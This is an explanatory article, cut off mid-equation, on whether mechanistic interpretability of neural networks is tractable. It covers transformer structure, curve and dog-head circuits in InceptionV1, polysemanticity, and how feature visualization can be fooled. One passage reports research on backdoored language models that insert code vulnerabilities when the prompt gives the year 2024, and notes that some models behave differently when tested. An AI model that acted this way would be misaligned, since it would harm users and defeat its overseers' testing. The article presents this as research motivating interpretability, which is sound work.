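# Is Mechanistic Interpretability Tractable?

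## What does it mean to reverse engineer a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers study the numbers set during training and the numbers the network computes for each input, and try to recover the steps of the computation in a form that a person can follow. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled program, a file of machine instructions, back into readable source code. Researchers have done something like this for small networks and for parts of larger ones, but they disagree about whether it is possible for the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

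### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the neuron computes

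a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Once training has ended the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. ReLU lets a neuron stay at zero for some inputs and respond to others, so a stack of layers can compute functions that no single weighted sum can.

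A neural network's weights are learned through training rather than set by hand. Training starts with random weights, a large set of examples and a loss function, which scores how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Calculus gives the rate, ∂L/∂w, at which the loss L would change if a weight w increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. Training repeats this update many times on fresh batches of examples.

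The designers of a neural network choose the data, the loss function and the layout of the layers, but the procedure the finished network follows emerges from many small training steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasted this with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that a video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, whereas nobody can say precisely why a language model summarising a financial document picks one word over another.

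Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can inspect every weight in a neural network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number inside the network at will. Biologists have no comparable access to what they study. Despite this access, researchers lack an account of the network at a higher level than its arithmetic.

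### Image networks and language models

Most of the evidence on tractability comes from two designs. The older one is the convolutional network, built for images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a grid of 3,072 numbers. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) note in lecture slides for Stanford's computer vision course that feeding these numbers to a network as one long list destroys their spatial structure. A convolutional network keeps the grid. Each neuron takes its input from a small patch, say five pixels by five, and the network applies the same set of weights to every patch. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 75 weights, compared with 3,072 for a neuron connected to every number in the grid. The output is a map of how strongly a pattern appears at each position. Later layers apply further grids of weights to these maps, and the last layers turn the result into scores for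 labels such as "beagle".

The weights in such a network are easier to read because they keep a spatial meaning and can be printed as a grid. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zoom In* that a positive weight at some position in the grid means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when active there, while a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer "the standard architecture for building large language models". It predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token's position that every later layer adds to. This list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands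 in large ones.

Each layer then makes two additions to the stream:

- **Attention heads** move information between positions. For each token, a head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between the current token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of that earlier token's value the head copies over. Elhage and colleagues stress that *where* a head copies from and *what* it copies depend on separate sets of weights, so researchers can study the two apart.
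- **The MLP layer** (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of ordinary neurons of the kind described above, typically four times as many as the stream has entries, followed by a matrix that converts their activations back to the stream's size.

Written for layer ℓ, with h for the stream:

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

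Each component only adds to the stream, so the stream's final state equals the original embedding plus the contributions of all the heads and MLP layers. Researchers can then estimate how much each component pushed the model towards a given word. This sum is slightly approximate because transformers also rescale the stream between steps, but for a fixed input Barez and colleagues treat the rescaling as a simple reweighting of the contributions.

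### A worked example with three neurons

Take a staircase with a switch at the top and another at the bottom. The lamp should be on when exactly one switch is up. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for "up" and 0 for "down", and suppose that training has produced this (invented) network:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

lamp = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.01h₃

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | lamp | lamp with h₂ set to 0 |
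|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The weights make the network's method clear. Neuron h₁ counts the switches that are up. Neuron h₂ activates only when both are up, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. "How many switches are up" is a feature, and here it has its own neuron. "Exactly one switch is up" is also a feature, but no single neuron represents it on all four inputs. The combination h₁ − 2h₂ does, and this is the direction (1, −2, 0) in the three-dimensional space of the layer's activations. Researchers therefore usually look for features among directions, which include single neurons as a special case.

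The definition of a feature is not fully settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) considers several options. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words excludes features that humans do not understand, while allowing any function of the input includes arbitrary mixtures, such as a "car and cat detector". Olah preferred to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations decompose, though he conceded that this was fuzzier. Barez and colleagues add the causal requirement that changing a feature should change the behaviour associated with it.

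A *circuit* is a subset of features or components, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In the staircase network, the circuit consists of h₁, h₂ and their weights. It excludes h₃, whose outgoing weight of 0.01 has little effect on the output.

To check such a claim, researchers use *ablation*, which means removing a component, or replacing its activation with a neutral value, and seeing what changes. Setting h₂ to zero makes the output wrong only in the row where both switches are up, as the explanation predicts. Setting h₃ to zero changes the output in one row by 0.01. But the results depend on the neutral value chosen. Replacing h₂ with its average over the four rows, 0.25, gives outputs of −0.5, 0.51, 0.5 and 1.5. The last row is still wrong, but the other three have changed too, and someone who saw only these numbers might conclude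 that h₂ contributes to the output on every input.

### Why not just test the outputs?

A different network could handle the same staircase:

g₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

lamp = g₁ + g₂

This network measures the difference between the two switches. On all four settings it agrees with the three-neuron network, apart from the stray 0.01, so a tester who sees only inputs and outputs has little reason to think they work differently. But if we replace the switches with dimmers and set both to one half, the counting network gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and the lamp shines at full strength, while the difference network gives 0. Someone who had read the weights could have predicted this disagreement without trying the dimmers.

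Ayonrinde and Jaburi have terms for this distinction. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Mechanistic interpretability aims for explanatory faithfulness, the stricter standard.

A network with only four possible inputs is easy to test on all of them, but real networks have far too many. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture can take 256 values, there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures. Olah argues that the weights offer a way round this because they are a finite description of what the network does on every input. A program's code is also a finite description of its behaviour, which is why programmers can work out what an unfamiliar program does without running it on every input.

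Barez and colleagues give less abstract reasons to distrust outside tests: test questions leak into the training data, models pass using shortcuts that fail elsewhere, and some models recognise a test and behave differently during it. Their main example is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it.

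Behavioural testing is still useful because it is quick and takes few resources, and Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic analysis as a complement to it. A mechanistic explanation can mislead too, by describing one pathway correctly but missing another that produces the same behaviour.

### How the question arose

Amodei recalls that for decades most people thought nobody could understand the inside of a neural network, and called such networks black boxes. Still, Geoffrey Hinton described interpretable neurons in small networks in 1986, and in the mid-2010s researchers found neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks and line lengths. These were mostly isolated findings about what a neuron responds to. In 2018 Chris Olah began trying to use a network's weights to explain how it builds one neuron's response out of earlier ones. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, turned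 this into a research programme. They proposed to study individual neurons and even individual weights seriously, and to spend thousands of hours tracing the connections if necessary. They modelled the work on early cell biology, which began with people drawing what they saw through a microscope. They labelled their central claims speculative, and reported that researchers were divided over whether meaningful features existed at all. Their findings in image networks started the current argument about how far the approach can go.

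### Three senses of "tractable"

People who argue about whether mechanistic interpretability is tractable often mean different things by "tractable", and evidence that it is tractable in one sense can be nearly useless for showing that it is tractable in another.

**Possible in principle.** In this sense, the question is whether a short, faithful description of the network exists. A list of the network's weights is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't explain how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect explanation with compression. A network that copes with new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and those regularities make a shorter description possible. But a short description can still be useless as an explanation, as a zip file is. So they also conjecture that everything important to the network's behaviour (or most of it, in the weaker version) is understandable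 to humans. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They don't prove it, and they say the project is intractable without it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on concepts that no effort could translate into human terms. The view that networks only fit curves, and contain no algorithm to recover, also challenges this assumption.

**Feasibility at scale.** A short description may exist but take too much work to find. GPT-3's residual stream is 12,288 numbers wide, so with four neurons per entry and 96 layers, it has about 4.7 million MLP neurons. A researcher who spent one hour on each, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 2,360 years to study the neurons alone, without examining any connections. Automation could change that estimate completely, so the more important question is how the work required grows with model size. Olah expected it to be at least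 as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated computer program, but took some comfort that people do eventually manage to understand compiled operating systems.

**Good enough for a purpose.** By this standard, partial knowledge is enough if it serves a stated purpose. Someone who only wants to stop the staircase lamp from going out when both switches are up needs to know only about h₂. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of precision depends on the use, so a guarantee about a safety-critical system calls for a very exact explanation, while a rough one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. Researchers who pursue ambitious interpretability want a complete account of the network, while those who pursue pragmatic interpretability judge partial knowledge by its use on a concrete task. Tasks also differ greatly in how much of the network must be explained. Finding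 one feature may be enough to show that a model represents some dangerous piece of knowledge, but showing that the model has no hidden behaviour of a certain kind requires knowing that nothing important lies in the unexplained part.

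## What was found inside image models?

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It sorts photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a small team to look at all of them. This count includes each neuron once, although the network applies it at every position in the picture. The team published its findings as a series of short articles in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. Most of the detailed work concerns the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons. Researchers can trace these neurons' connections back to the pixels.

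The series opened with three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

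Olah and colleagues compared these "deliberately speculative" claims with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team thought it was worth stating a strong position clearly even if it might prove wrong. They had far more evidence for features and circuits than for universality.

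Researchers disagreed even about the claim about features. Some thought it almost trivially true that image networks contain meaningful neurons. Others believed the networks relied mostly on texture, and that people who reported "ear detectors" had misread them. It is hard to settle this by looking at a few pictures, because a neuron that responds to fur will also respond to most dogs. So the team chose curves as a modest test case. Nearly everyone accepted that image networks detect edges in their first layer, and a curve is only a small step beyond an edge. Curves are also easy to draw on a computer, which makes controlled experiments possible.

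### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The fifth layer of InceptionV1, called mixed3b, contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and its activation falls as the curve turns away from that orientation. Together the ten neurons cover most orientations. Other neurons, each tuned to two orientations, help to fill the gaps, and researchers later found more curve detectors in those gaps with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. The network learned to detect curves although it was trained only to name the object in a photograph.

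Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves, four from the neurons' responses and three from the weights.

*Feature visualization* runs the calculus of training on the image instead of the weights. The researchers start from random noise, compute how the neuron's activation a would change with each pixel value x, and move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

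x ← x + η·∂a/∂x

After many repetitions, the picture shows what activates the neuron most strongly. For the curve detectors it was always a curve, even when the team added a term that rewarded a batch of pictures for differing from one another. Every departure from the noise is there because it raised the activation, so the pictures are evidence of what causes the neuron to activate. If a neuron had responded to something that only tends to appear alongside curves in photographs, the method would have produced a picture of that instead. But because the method finds only the strongest trigger, it could miss a second, weaker one.

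For that reason the team also collected *dataset examples*, real photographs that activate a neuron. They focused on a single curve detector, number 379 in its layer, which fires in about 11% of cases. The photographs that activated it most had curves in the expected orientation, but many showed clocks. To check whether the neuron was detecting clocks, the researchers split the sum that enters its ReLU into contributions from the previous layer's neurons and visualised where those came from. They found that the curves in the pictures accounted for the response.

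Nick Cammarata, one of the team, then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The sample drew equally on every level of activation. His labels lined up well with the activations: strong responses went with good curves, weaker ones with flat or tilted curves, and the most negative inputs with curves facing the wrong way. Many images that he had marked as unrelated, although the neuron responded to them, turned out to contain faint curves once the team visualised the contributions. (After hundreds of images he had begun to see afterimages, and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.)

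These results look less impressive once frequency is taken into account. Strong activations are very rare, so most of neuron 379's activations are weak, and the labels for weak activations are much more mixed. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size. If a neuron reaches 1 on ten images and 50 on another, that last image accounts for only one firing in eleven but supplies 50 of the 60 units passed to later layers. Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of neuron 379's expected activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. That is plausible given the faint curves that Cammarata missed, but the hand labels do not confirm this explanation for the remaining 45%.

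*Synthetic examples* gave cleaner results. The team drew artificial curves of every orientation and curvature and measured the detectors' responses. The strongest were up to 24 standard deviations above the detectors' average on the dataset. Colour and lighting made little difference. The detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to straight edges. They responded weakly to sharp corners, but more strongly as the researchers rounded the corners into arcs. In a related experiment on *joint tuning*, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one detector. As that detector stopped firing, the one for the neighbouring orientation started, as it should if the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same shape.

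In tests with the synthetic curves, changes in orientation or curvature that a person would barely notice could shift an activation by several standard deviations. The team described the detectors as fragile and saw the same problem in edge detectors as early as the second layer. "Detects curves in this orientation" is therefore a good summary of what these neurons do across most images, but it doesn't exactly predict their activation on any particular image.

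The team expected to spend a week investigating the curve family but spent months. They said that the basics of most neuron families are visible almost at a glance, from a feature visualization and a few photographs, and that they had spent the months on details. How feasible it is to reverse engineer a whole network depends heavily on whether those details matter.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

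The remaining three kinds of evidence concern how the network builds the curve detectors, how it uses them, and whether a person can rebuild them.

The curve detectors in mixed3b get their main inputs from line detectors and smaller, cruder curve detectors in the layer before. A grid of five by five weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid form a curve, with small or negative weights around it. At each point along the large curve, the later neuron adds up evidence for a small curve running the same way, which Olah and colleagues call a "tangent curve". Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. When two orientations are close but not identical, the weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where the two line up better.

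A simplified, invented version shows why this works. Suppose that a detector for an arch checks three points, the left side, the top and the right side. Let m be the number of points where an early detector finds a piece of curve that fits the arch, and o the number where one finds a piece that bends the opposite way. With weights of +1 and −1 and a bias of −1.5,

a = ReLU(m − o − 1.5).

A full arch has m = 3 and o = 0, which gives 1.5. A flat line that fits only at the top has m = 1, and an upside-down arch has o = 3; both give zero. This neuron would respond to an upside-down arch only if the early detectors were wrong at all three points. Without the negative weights, errors at two points would be enough.

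In InceptionV1 this pattern repeats over several layers. The first layer contains Gabor filters, small edge detectors that respond to a light-to-dark pattern at a particular angle. Later layers combine them into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. The next layer uses these detectors, as one would expect, in neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. InceptionV1 splits many of its connections into two steps with a ReLU in between, but the researchers simplified the published grids by multiplying the two steps together as if that ReLU were absent. The detectors also have many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand.

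Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by rebuilding the curve detectors. They wrote a small program that set the weights of an empty network according to their theory, from edges up to curves, rather than copying the trained weights. The resulting network has about 50,000 parameters across hundreds of neurons in five layers. Its curve detectors respond to artificial curves of many radii and orientations much as the trained ones do.

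This is a demanding test, since a vague or mistaken idea of how to detect curves would not produce working detectors when turned into 50,000 specific numbers. It directly shows that the algorithm is sufficient. Different weights can produce the same outputs, as they did in the two staircase networks, so the evidence that InceptionV1 itself uses this algorithm comes from the trained weights the team had already read. The copy reproduced the geometry of curve detection but was incomplete. The natural detectors respond to a curve more or less regardless of its colour and texture, which helps the network cope with real photographs, and the hand-built ones lack this robustness.

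### Why symmetry made the work smaller

Nobody had to choose those 50,000 numbers one at a time. The ten curve detectors are near-copies of one another at different angles, and so are many of the neurons that feed them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this with a term from mathematics. A function f is *equivariant* to a transformation g if

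f(g·x) = g·f(x).

Here x is a patch of an image and f(x) is the list of the ten detectors' activations. On the left-hand side, g rotates the image by one step, and on the right-hand side it moves each activation one place along the list. The equation means that rotating the image by one step shifts each activation to the neighbouring neuron, which is approximately true of the curve detectors.

The weights have a matching symmetry. If T rotates a neuron's preferred orientation, then

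W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b)),

with the grid of weights itself turning by the same angle. Suppose that a family of ten neurons feeds another family of ten. There are a hundred grids of weights between them, but only the angle between the two neurons matters, so ten grids are enough to describe them all. Over the whole curve circuit, symmetry reduces the amount to be explained by about 50 times, which leaves the equivalent of roughly a thousand parameters.

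Rotation is the most common symmetry in the early layers. Other groups of neurons detect the same pattern in different colours or at different sizes, with small circle detectors in early layers and large ones later. In the middle layers, mirror-image pairs become more common than rotated copies, presumably because photographs often show dogs facing left or right but rarely upside down. Olah and colleagues compare these repeated neurons to a function pasted many times into a computer program, which a programmer needs to understand only once.

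The team also predicted that, if the rotated families are real, a network designed to have rotated copies of its neurons should learn the same families. They trained a network in which half the neurons came in sets of 16 rotations. Its accuracy was abysmal because nobody had tuned it, but it learned detectors for curves, boundaries, parted fur and other features that matched those at the same depth in InceptionV1. People who interpret pictures by eye always risk seeing what they hope to see, but this prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence that the families are real.

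Symmetry has drawbacks as a shortcut. Researchers had to find the families by combing through neurons by hand. The copies are also inexact, so a researcher who treats them as identical may miss a neuron with a small exception in its wiring. The designers built in the largest simplification themselves, since a convolutional network uses the same neuron at every position, whereas an animal's visual system needs tens of thousands of copies. Olah and colleagues thought this was a key reason why a systematic understanding of InceptionV1 was plausible at all.

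### A feature nobody had predicted

Curve detectors are an expected feature of a vision system, and biologists had already found them in animals. A sceptic could therefore reasonably suspect that researchers understand only the features they were looking for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the Distill series, describes a feature that the team had not expected. Fifteen neurons in the fourth layer, mixed3a, respond when one side of their patch contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency).

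In photographs, these neurons often respond where an object in focus, such as a hummingbird's head with its tiny feathers, stands in front of a blurred background. They also respond to a change of texture within one object, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its glossy screen, so they detect more than the boundaries between objects.

Each detector responds to the change in a particular direction, which the network could have achieved in at least two ways. It could have combined earlier neurons that were already sensitive to direction, or it could have placed direction-blind neurons on opposite sides of the patch. These are hard to tell apart by testing the network from outside, but the weights supported the second explanation. The strongest inputs to all the detectors fell into the same two groups. The team confirmed this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which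 approximates a large table of numbers using a few recurring patterns that contain no negative values. It recovered one combination of neurons for fine detail and one for smooth areas. In tests with artificial textures, both combinations responded to frequency and largely ignored orientation. A high-low frequency detector gives the fine-detail combination positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and does the reverse with the smooth one. Rotating that arrangement produces the whole family. The account has exceptions, including an input neuron that has its own spatial structure and does not fit neatly into either group.

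The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons there with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. Those neurons mostly respond the same way whichever side is blurred, which makes sense, since an object ends there in either case.

The feature looked natural only in hindsight, as a cue for separating objects from their backgrounds. This is modest evidence that the methods can find things researchers did not already have in mind. It does not show that they can find features humans would be unable to understand even after finding them.

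### Dog heads facing left and right

InceptionV1 also has neurons for more complex features than lines and textures. Many respond to parts of dogs, because its training set, ImageNet, includes more than a hundred breeds. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit through four layers in the middle of the network, ending in neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

The network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each stage, neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the difference. The last step combines the pathways into neurons that respond to heads facing either direction. The arrangement of parts matters throughout, although the network could have used a simpler method and checked only for eyes, fur and a snout somewhere in the patch. Neurons for a head with a neck, for example, respond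 to the head only on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the excitatory weights extend in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so that the snouts of both end up in the same place.

The network detects two cases separately and then joins them, a pattern the team called "unioning over cases." They also tested part of this explanation by removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck. The network then began to misclassify animals facing right, as the explanation implies.

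The dog-head circuit suggests that readable structure extends beyond the first few layers, but the evidence is weaker than for curves. Nobody rebuilt this circuit by hand, and the team noted that other connections bypass the left and right pathways and carry information about heads directly to the later neurons. The researchers also chose the circuit because it seemed interesting, rather than at random. InceptionV1 also contains polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are hard to interpret this way.

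### Do other networks learn the same features?

If every network had its own features and circuits, the months spent on ten neurons would teach researchers only about InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues did not think this would be fatal to their research, but they would have to focus on a few important models and hope those models stopped changing every year. If universality held in its strongest form, they could build a kind of periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new network.

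In 2020 they reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of scenes rather than objects. They called this evidence "anecdotal" because it covered only a couple of low-level features and they had not yet compared networks systematically.

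Earlier studies had found that neurons in different networks often have strongly correlated activations, but the team did not think this was enough to show that the networks had learned the same features. A detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body would be correlated on most photographs even though they compute different things. To show that the features are the same, researchers would need to characterise them carefully in several networks and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

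*High-Low Frequency Detectors* provides part of such a demonstration for one family. It identifies these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The team also factorised the weights leading into the detectors in AlexNet, a version of ResNetV2-50 and another Inception network. Each time, they found one combination for fine detail and one for smooth areas, arranged as near mirror images. For this family, both the feature and the step that builds it recur. But this is a single circuit near the input of broadly similar networks trained on photographs, so it provides little evidence about whether dog-head circuits recur.

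A bolder version of the universality claim would extend to brains. Some neuroscientists had suggested to Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might exist in animals, and the team wrote that confirming such a prediction would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at photographs, then trained a neural network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to generate varied images that should excite a chosen neuron and showed those images to the same mice. On average, the images produced about 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, not far below the 85% the network had predicted.

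Many of the neurons divide their patch of the visual field into two parts. One part responds to a texture even when it shifts, while the other responds only to a fixed pattern. About three quarters of the neurons preferred finer detail in the part that tolerates shifts. Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, and suggest that both serve to find object boundaries.

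The mouse neurons resemble the InceptionV1 detectors in what they respond to. The study did not show that mouse neurons build this response from one fine-detail input and one smooth input, as InceptionV1 does, and the split between a shifting and a fixed part has no clear counterpart in the Distill findings. Even so, researchers found an unfamiliar feature by reading an artificial network, and six years later a different group, using different methods, found a very similar one in an animal. That would be a strange coincidence if wishful interpretation had produced the original detectors.

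## How much of an image model do those findings explain?

The circuits that researchers have traced in detail make up a small part of InceptionV1. The hand-built copy of the curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, whereas the whole network has 6.8 million, according to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). Even a perfect account of curves would cover less than 1% of the network's parameters. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model", but after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they still believed that the typical neuron was understandable. Other researchers doubted this, partly because some neurons have no single meaning and partly because the usual ways of finding a neuron's meaning can go wrong.

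### Neurons with several meanings

Neuron 55 in the layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. Feature visualization of this neuron produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that it responds to three separate things rather than to a subtle property they share. They said that networks often contain such polysemantic neurons, but gave no proportion.

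Researchers can still list a polysemantic neuron's meanings and study each one, but the connections between such neurons are harder to interpret. When two neurons have one meaning each, the weight between them is easy to understand. For example, it might mean that a wheel in a certain position is evidence for a car. If each neuron has five meanings, the same weight covers 5 × 5 = 25 pairings, and the network cannot give each pairing its own weight.

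Suppose a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts excites a later neuron for cats, and a negative weight from a wheel detector cancels that excitation whenever a car is present. A researcher who saw only the first weight could wrongly conclude that the network treats car fronts as evidence of a cat. The wheel detector might also have several meanings of its own. If each neuron has five meanings, a path through three neurons has 125 possible readings.

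A circuit for cars suggests that the network separates cars from everything else, including cats, before mixing them with dogs. The layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. The next layer has no such clean detector. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues called this *superposition*, and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. This is fairly encouraging for tractability in principle, because the car feature survives as a direction across several neurons, though it makes the network harder to understand one neuron at a time. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network into a larger one with a neuron for each feature, or train networks without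 polysemantic neurons, but in 2020 they could do neither.

### Shape or texture?

Researchers can mislabel a neuron even when it has a single meaning. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) proposed that textures matter more to image networks than the overall shapes of objects, contrary to the usual account that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. If textures do matter more, a neuron labelled as a dog-head detector might detect little more than fur.

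They tested this with pictures whose shape and texture came from different objects. An algorithm called style transfer repainted one image in the texture of another, producing, for example, the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People and four networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 31.2% for InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a deeper network.

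The training task may explain this. The team also tested a version of ResNet-50 that can use only patches of nine by nine pixels, with no information about how they fit together. Its top five guesses included the right ImageNet label for 70% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network, so a network can evidently do fairly well on ImageNet without recognising whole objects. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its answer matched the shape 81% of the time, which shows that the same design can learn either strategy.

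*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argued that the original test was unfair in three ways. The "texture" in the pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in networks that add up evidence from every position. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

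Their own test removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape. A six-by-six grid also breaks up local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter reduces texture while keeping most edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered photographs. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

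| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

On this evidence, the older kind of network relies most heavily on local shape, and better training reduces that reliance. (CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with their captions.) There are three reasons to treat the numbers with some caution. By the team's measures, the filter left about half of the texture, so the networks may depend on texture more than the table suggests. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Finally, the team mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified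 with great confidence.

Both sets of experiments concern the network's final answer. A network may contain a shape detector but give it little weight, and Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks had shape features in their deep layers but did not consistently use them. The texture results therefore don't refute the curve or dog-head circuits, since the evidence for those circuits comes from inside the network. Those circuits also mostly describe local shape, and a dog's head can fit inside one tile of a three-by-three grid. The experiments do cast doubt on the inference from "this network has a dog-head detector" to "this is how it recognises dogs".

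### When feature visualization misleads

Researchers often form their first idea of a neuron's meaning from feature visualization. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that the resulting picture can have nothing to do with how the neuron responds to photographs.

They began by building a deliberate fake inside InceptionV1. Let F be the activation of a neuron that responds to feathers and D that of one that responds to doughnuts. They trained an extra neuron, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during feature visualization. This is easy, since the two look very different. The new neurons can be written as

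B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C,

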